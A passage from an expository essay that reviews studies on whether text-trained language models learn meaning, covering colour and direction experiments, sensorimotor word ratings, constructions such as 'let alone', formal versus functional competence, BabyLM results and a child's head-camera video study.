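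Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024). The scores separated entailed sentences from others better than chance, but mostly in the wrong direction, since the models gave entailed sentences higher probabilities than the theory predicts. This may be because people write more redundantly than the theory assumes. In six collections of text, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed from the five before them, while the theory predicts less than 0.01%. Writers repeat themselves for emphasis and sum up what they have said. One restaurant reviewer, for example, listed everything wrong with the oysters and then added that they were disappointing.

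The theory's model of speakers therefore needs changing, but its basic idea holds up. What people write depends on what their sentences mean, so learning relations such as entailment helps a model predict text. This counts against Bender and Koller's third premise if meaning includes such relations, but it does not show that a model can learn what words refer to. If someone swapped "cat" and "dog" throughout the training text, a model would learn the same entailments with the two words exchanged, and nothing in the text would reveal the swap.

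### What blind children know about seeing

A learner may need some connection to the world outside text, but it does not need every sense. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a girl, blind almost from birth, who used "look" and "see" sensibly at about three. When they told her to look up, she reached upwards with her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children turned their faces up. When they said she could touch a table but not look at it, she just tapped it, and when they said she could now look at it, she explored it with her hands. She also knew that sight works differently for other people. She held up a toy to let her mother see it and hid it to stop her mother from seeing it.

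The girl could use touch in place of sight to learn "look", but she had no such substitute for colour. She still learned that colour words apply to objects and not to ideas, and most of this knowledge must have come from what people said. Landau and Gleitman argued that sentence structure also helps children to tell verbs such as "look" and "see" apart. English allows "look at the ball" and "see that it has gone", but not "see at the ball" or "look that it has gone". A network trained on text has access to the same kind of clue.

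However, the girl could also touch things, hear them and talk with people about them. Bender and Koller stress talking with people. They cite a remark in a 1976 study that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. They also cite experiments in which toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Television provides pictures as well as words, so if the remark is right, children need interaction more than pictures. A blind child gets plenty of interaction, and can use words already connected to touch and sound to make sense of words like "red". A network trained only on text has no such words to start from.

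## What models trained on text know about meaning

People describe colours, directions and objects partly according to how they look and behave. A model trained only on text might therefore learn that orange is closer to red than to green, even though it has never seen a colour. Researchers have tested for this kind of knowledge by comparing models' internal states and answers with human perception and judgement.

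### Colours and directions

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used data from a study in which 51 people each named 330 colour samples. From these names, they placed 18 common colour words in a three-dimensional space where the distance between two words matches how different their colours look. They then checked whether words with similar internal states in three language models also name similar colours.

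They measured the match with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two orderings of similarity are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The best layer of BERT reached 0.26 when the words appeared in ordinary sentences. For two randomly chosen pairs of colour words, the pair that is more alike in BERT is also more alike in human vision about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant.

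The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. Colour words that often occur in fixed combinations with other words matched less well.

In a second test, they fitted a linear mapping from each model's states to positions in the colour space. They scored it by the share of variation in colour that it predicted, minus the share it predicted for shuffled colours. BERT scored up to 0.76. Simple counts of which words occur next to each colour word scored 0.70 to 0.72, so most of this information is available from neighbouring words without a large network. None of the three models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) was trained to predict the next word.

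Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained only on text. If someone swapped "cat" and "dog" throughout a text, the text alone could not reveal the swap, but a few examples from outside it might be enough to establish what many words refer to. Patel and Pavlick compare this to being lost in the woods, where someone who learns which way is north immediately knows which way is south.

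Each small world was a grid of zeros containing a single 1. A grid with the 1 in the top right corner, for example, was labelled "northeast". The prompt gave labelled examples of some directions, such as north and east, and the model had to name a direction missing from the examples, such as south. For colours, the input was three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue.

GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes or labelled grids from the web. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds, so that "north" might point east and "east" might point south. A model that relies on how the words relate to one another should do just as well in a rotated world. In other worlds, they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed those relations. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-3's first answer was right for words missing from the examples.

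| Words | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among these words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, top and so on (6) | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Compass directions (8) | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Colours (367) | 23 | 21 | 11 | 0 |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so memorization cannot explain its success. The four GPT-2 models, which have at most 1.5 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, did no better than guessing on directions. GPT-3's scores were modest, although it was right on 60% to 64% of the directions when any of its three most probable answers counted. The scoring for colours was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red".

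The grids are also text, so GPT-3 did not connect any words to things it perceived. But the result makes it plausible that a text-trained model could infer many such connections from only a few.

### Human ratings of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, covered far more words. They used two existing collections of ratings, in which people had rated about 4,442 words, including "flower" and "justice", on 18 features. Seven features, such as how exciting or concrete something is, are not directly about the senses or the body. Six concern the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and five concern actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or torso.

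The researchers gave the same instructions to four models and compared each model's ratings with those of individual people. The benchmark was how well individual people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Also trained on images? | Non-sensory (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
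|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models did not reach the human benchmark on any sensory or motor feature. The pattern was much the same after controlling for how concrete the words are. The researchers suggest that people may describe their movements less often than what they see or hear, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

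Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 agreed with people better than GPT-3.5 did, and the improvement was larger for features more closely related to vision. How closely a feature was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 features, and for 26% when Gemini was compared with PaLM. If GPT-4 were only a stronger model in general, there would be no obvious reason for this pattern.

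But images cannot be the whole explanation, because they reveal little about taste, and GPT-4's judgments about taste also matched people's almost exactly as well as people's matched one another's. GPT-3.5 and Gemini were far below that level, even though Gemini was also trained on images.

The ratings are also an indirect measure of what a model has learned. A model could have learned a lot about flowers and still be bad at rating how much people experience them with their hands. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also received training beyond next-word prediction, so the study does not isolate what they learned from prediction alone.

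### "The better your syntax, the better your semantics"

Some grammatical patterns have a meaning of their own. "The better your syntax, the better your semantics" means that two things increase together, although no single word in it expresses this. Linguists who work in construction grammar call such a pairing of form and meaning a construction. Most of them think people learn the form and the meaning together, but networks seem to learn the form first.

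Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, tested masked language models on sentences like "The stronger you are, the faster you are". A simple probe could tell from the models' internal states whether a sentence contained this construction, with at least 80% accuracy from the middle layers on. To test meaning, the researchers gave the models pairs of such sentences, for example the one above and its counterpart with "weaker" and "slower". They added that Terry was stronger than John, and left a gap in a conclusion comparing Terry with John.

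The models should have given "faster" a higher probability than "slower" in the gap. The large version of BERT chose correctly 37% of the time when the wrong word had appeared more recently in the text, and 67% of the time when the right word had. Other models were biased towards particular words. When the researchers changed the premises so that the other word became correct, the base version of DeBERTa still chose the same word in 99.7% of cases.

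Weissweiler and colleagues concluded that none of the models performed clearly above chance. That seems slightly too harsh, because after one of their corrections for bias, the large version of RoBERTa chose correctly 69% to 78% of the time.

### Learning the form of "let alone" without its meaning

Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, asked what a network can learn about the rare construction "let alone" from 100 million words of BabyLM text, where it occurs fewer than 300 times. "Let alone" resembles "and" but has more restrictions. One can say "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate", but the sentence becomes ungrammatical with "could" in place of "couldn't". "Let alone" also can't join two complete clauses, and one can't say "It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that I couldn't lift".

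The researchers trained two transformers with 97 million parameters each to predict the next word. An answer counted as correct only if the model was right with the colours in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The models scored 88% to 99% on the three restrictions. They scored nearly as well when the researchers removed "let alone" and similar phrases such as "much less" from the training text. When the researchers removed every sentence containing "let", or every sentence containing "alone", scores on two of the three restrictions fell below 10%. Most of what the networks had learned about the phrase therefore came from other uses of its parts.

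The sentence about crates also implies that the red crate is harder to lift. The models should therefore have favored "The red crate is heavier than the blue crate" over the reverse more strongly than they did after "and". They got only 4.9% of these items right. GPT-4.1 scored 94% when the researchers asked it in a prompt which continuation was more likely to be true.

But the crates make the test hard, because only "let alone" indicates which one is heavier. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, therefore used objects with an obvious order, such as a tiny rock and a huge one. A model might then choose the right continuation just because it has learned that huge rocks are heavy. To rule this out, they measured how much "let alone" changed the model's preference compared with "or". The surprisals in this example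 are invented.

| First sentence | "Lifting a tiny rock is harder than lifting a huge one" | "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one | 9 bits | 7 bits | 2 bits |
| I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one | 10 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |

This model would get the item right because "let alone" raises its preference for the true continuation from 2 bits to 4. Random guessing would get 50% of items right.

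One study tested 36 models on "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Some scored above 90%. The three best were a masked model with 400 million parameters and two next-word predictors, with 1 billion and 12 billion. The larger predictor, Pythia 12B, also did well when the construction contradicted common sense. After "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", it shifted towards the continuation that tiny rocks are harder to lift. This is good evidence that next-word prediction can teach a network what the construction means, since knowledge about rocks would favour the opposite continuation.

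Pythia learned the grammar of these phrases much earlier in training than their meaning. Its progress on meaning correlated with its progress on a test of physical relations between objects (0.48), but not with its progress on BLiMP.

All the models trained on BabyLM-sized text failed the tests of meaning. This may be because of their size rather than the amount of text. BabyLM models usually have fewer than 400 million parameters, and almost every model that small failed, including those trained on far more text.

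### Who gave what to whom

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tested nine constructions, including more common ones. After "Anna bought Maria a gift", for instance, a model should prefer "The one who received the gift is Maria" to "The one who received the gift is Anna". After a sentence in which someone kicked "at" the ball, it should prefer the continuation that it is unclear whether the kick succeeded. At least two of three human judges gave the intended answer for 97% of a sample.

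BabyLM models scored near chance. Larger models generally did better, but even Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had trouble with some constructions. GPT-5 got most of them right, but it had an advantage because Oba and Sugawara used it to write the test sentences.

OLMo 2, an open model, reached about 80% on BLiMP after roughly 50 billion tokens of training and then hardly improved, while its scores on constructional meaning kept rising until training ended. At first the model seemed to guess. It then relied on shortcuts, such as choosing a particular noun in the sentence regardless of the question, but used them less later in training.

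In one experiment, Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words with invented ones, as in "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". People can still infer something about who did what from such sentences. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did much worse than with real words, though slightly better than chance. Much of its success with ordinary sentences therefore depended on familiar words, not just on the sentence pattern.

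### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished formal from functional competence, a distinction that fits many of these results. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as which sentences are grammatical. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowing facts, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people mean. Neuroscience provides some support for the distinction. The brain's language areas respond little when people do arithmetic or logic, and some people with severe language impairments can still reason well.

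Mahowald and colleagues argued that models were good at formal competence but still unreliable at functional competence, and that next-word prediction alone might not be enough for the latter. The strongest assistants of 2026 reason well, so a general claim that language models lack functional competence is out of date. But these assistants have had training beyond next-word prediction, so functional competence may still require more than prediction.

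Prediction alone gives models some functional competence, which goes beyond telling good sentences from bad ones. GPT-3 could work out compass directions from a few examples, and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model interpreted "let alone" correctly even in sentences that contradicted common sense.

Further training does not improve models uniformly. Oba and Sugawara compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 with versions trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions did better on constructions like "bought Maria a gift" but worse on "let alone" and "the stronger you are, the faster you are", so instruction training does not simply add an understanding of meaning that base models lack.

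Some further training may make a model's existing knowledge easier to use rather than add to it. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, reports that base models seem unable to judge whether a sentence is grammatical when asked, although their surprisals reflect grammaticality. In informal tests, base models could produce implausible sentences on request, such as one about a barking cat, but had trouble producing meaningless or ungrammatical ones. Both missing abilities seem to appear after a little further training, even on examples without judgements about grammar. A model could hardly learn English grammar from so few examples, so it presumably had that knowledge already.

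Lupyan also points out that base models are bad at conversation. The public paid little attention to GPT-3 but was impressed by ChatGPT, a version with further training. Lupyan judges a system by whether it can use language, which a five-year-old can do without being able to explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. By this standard, the further training matters a great deal, even if much of the knowledge came from prediction.

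None of these experiments shows where the long chains of reasoning in today's assistants come from. Training that rewards correct solutions could teach a model new ways to reason, or it could make the model more reliable at using methods it had already learned from text. To find out which, researchers would have to test the same model before and after this training, and give the earlier version enough examples and attempts to show what it can do.

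### World knowledge and conversation at child scale

Models trained on as many words as a child hears do much worse on meaning than on grammar. BabyLM includes a test called EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), in which a model is given a short description of a situation and must assign a higher probability to a statement that fits it than to one that doesn't. Charpentier and colleagues report that the 2025 models improved on EWoK during training, but their scores remained close to the 50% that guessing would give.

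Another BabyLM test, based on work by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, requires a model to track objects as someone moves them between numbered boxes. The model chooses among five descriptions of what a box contains. The wrong ones include what the box held earlier and what is in the next box, so the model can't succeed just by remembering which objects the text mentioned. Some models' scores started fairly high, fell and then rose again, which suggests that the early scores came from crude preferences rather than tracking the objects. In Kim and Schuster's original 2023 study, the only large models that tracked the objects with any success were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which had also learned from a lot of computer code.

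Perhaps small models do badly because their training text is too unlike conversation. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on 10 million words of exchanges between children and the people around them, in groups of three consecutive turns. They then trained copies of it to prefer a child's real reply over a random one. The table shows results, in percent, for these models and a baseline trained on other text.

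| Test | Guessing | Baseline | Dialogue model | After training on preferred replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the real reply over a random one | 50 | 58 | 64 | 68 |
| World knowledge | 50 | 52 | 50 | 50 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | 20 | 28 | 31 | 33 |
| BLiMP | 50 | 72 | 56 | 56 |

The dialogue model was better at recognising a suitable reply, but it learned nothing measurable about the world and did much worse on grammar. Padovani and colleagues also rewarded the model for replies that a larger model rated highly or would have produced. This had mixed effects and did not improve world knowledge either. The dialogue may have helped so little partly because transcripts leave out the toys and food that children and parents are talking about.

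Small models are also behind children in pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on what a speaker can be expected to say. The philosopher Paul Grice described maxims that people expect each other to follow in conversation, such as giving replies that are true, relevant and informative enough. If someone asks what you had for breakfast, "food" is true but not informative enough. As Charpentier and colleagues recount, Raha Askari and others (2025) tested whether BabyLM models could tell replies that follow these maxims from replies that violate them. Models trained on more text did better, but those trained on 100 million words still did much worse than children.

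### Whether images help

If small models lack knowledge of the world, pictures might provide it. The BabyLM challenge has a track in which half of the 100 million words are captions paired with images. The organisers' two models for this track averaged 54.7 and 55.8 points on the challenge's language tests, about the same as a plain GPT-2 trained only on text, which averaged 55.4. The track's one entry in 2025 averaged 49.0 and also did worse than the organisers' models on tests with images.

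These results are weak evidence that images are useless for learning language. The organisers supplied images that a separate network had already processed, and a study by Ganescu and others suggests that this limited what the models could learn from them. Captioned photographs also differ from what a child sees while someone is talking.

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) came closer to a child's experience in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network to give similar internal representations to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different representations to mismatched frames and words.

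Given a word such as "ball" and four frames, the network picked the matching frame 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the frames and utterances were shuffled during training, it did hardly better than chance. With photographs of objects against a plain background, which looked quite different from the child's surroundings, the normally trained network was right about 35% of the time.

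The recordings covered only about 1% of the time the child was awake, so a general-purpose network can begin to connect words to things with very little experience. But the task was easier because the child had turned towards interesting objects and the researchers had supplied the speech as written words. The test also mostly covered names for visible things, which are probably the easiest words to learn this way. The network learned by matching words to images instead of predicting the next word, so its success does not show that text alone can teach what "ball" refers to.
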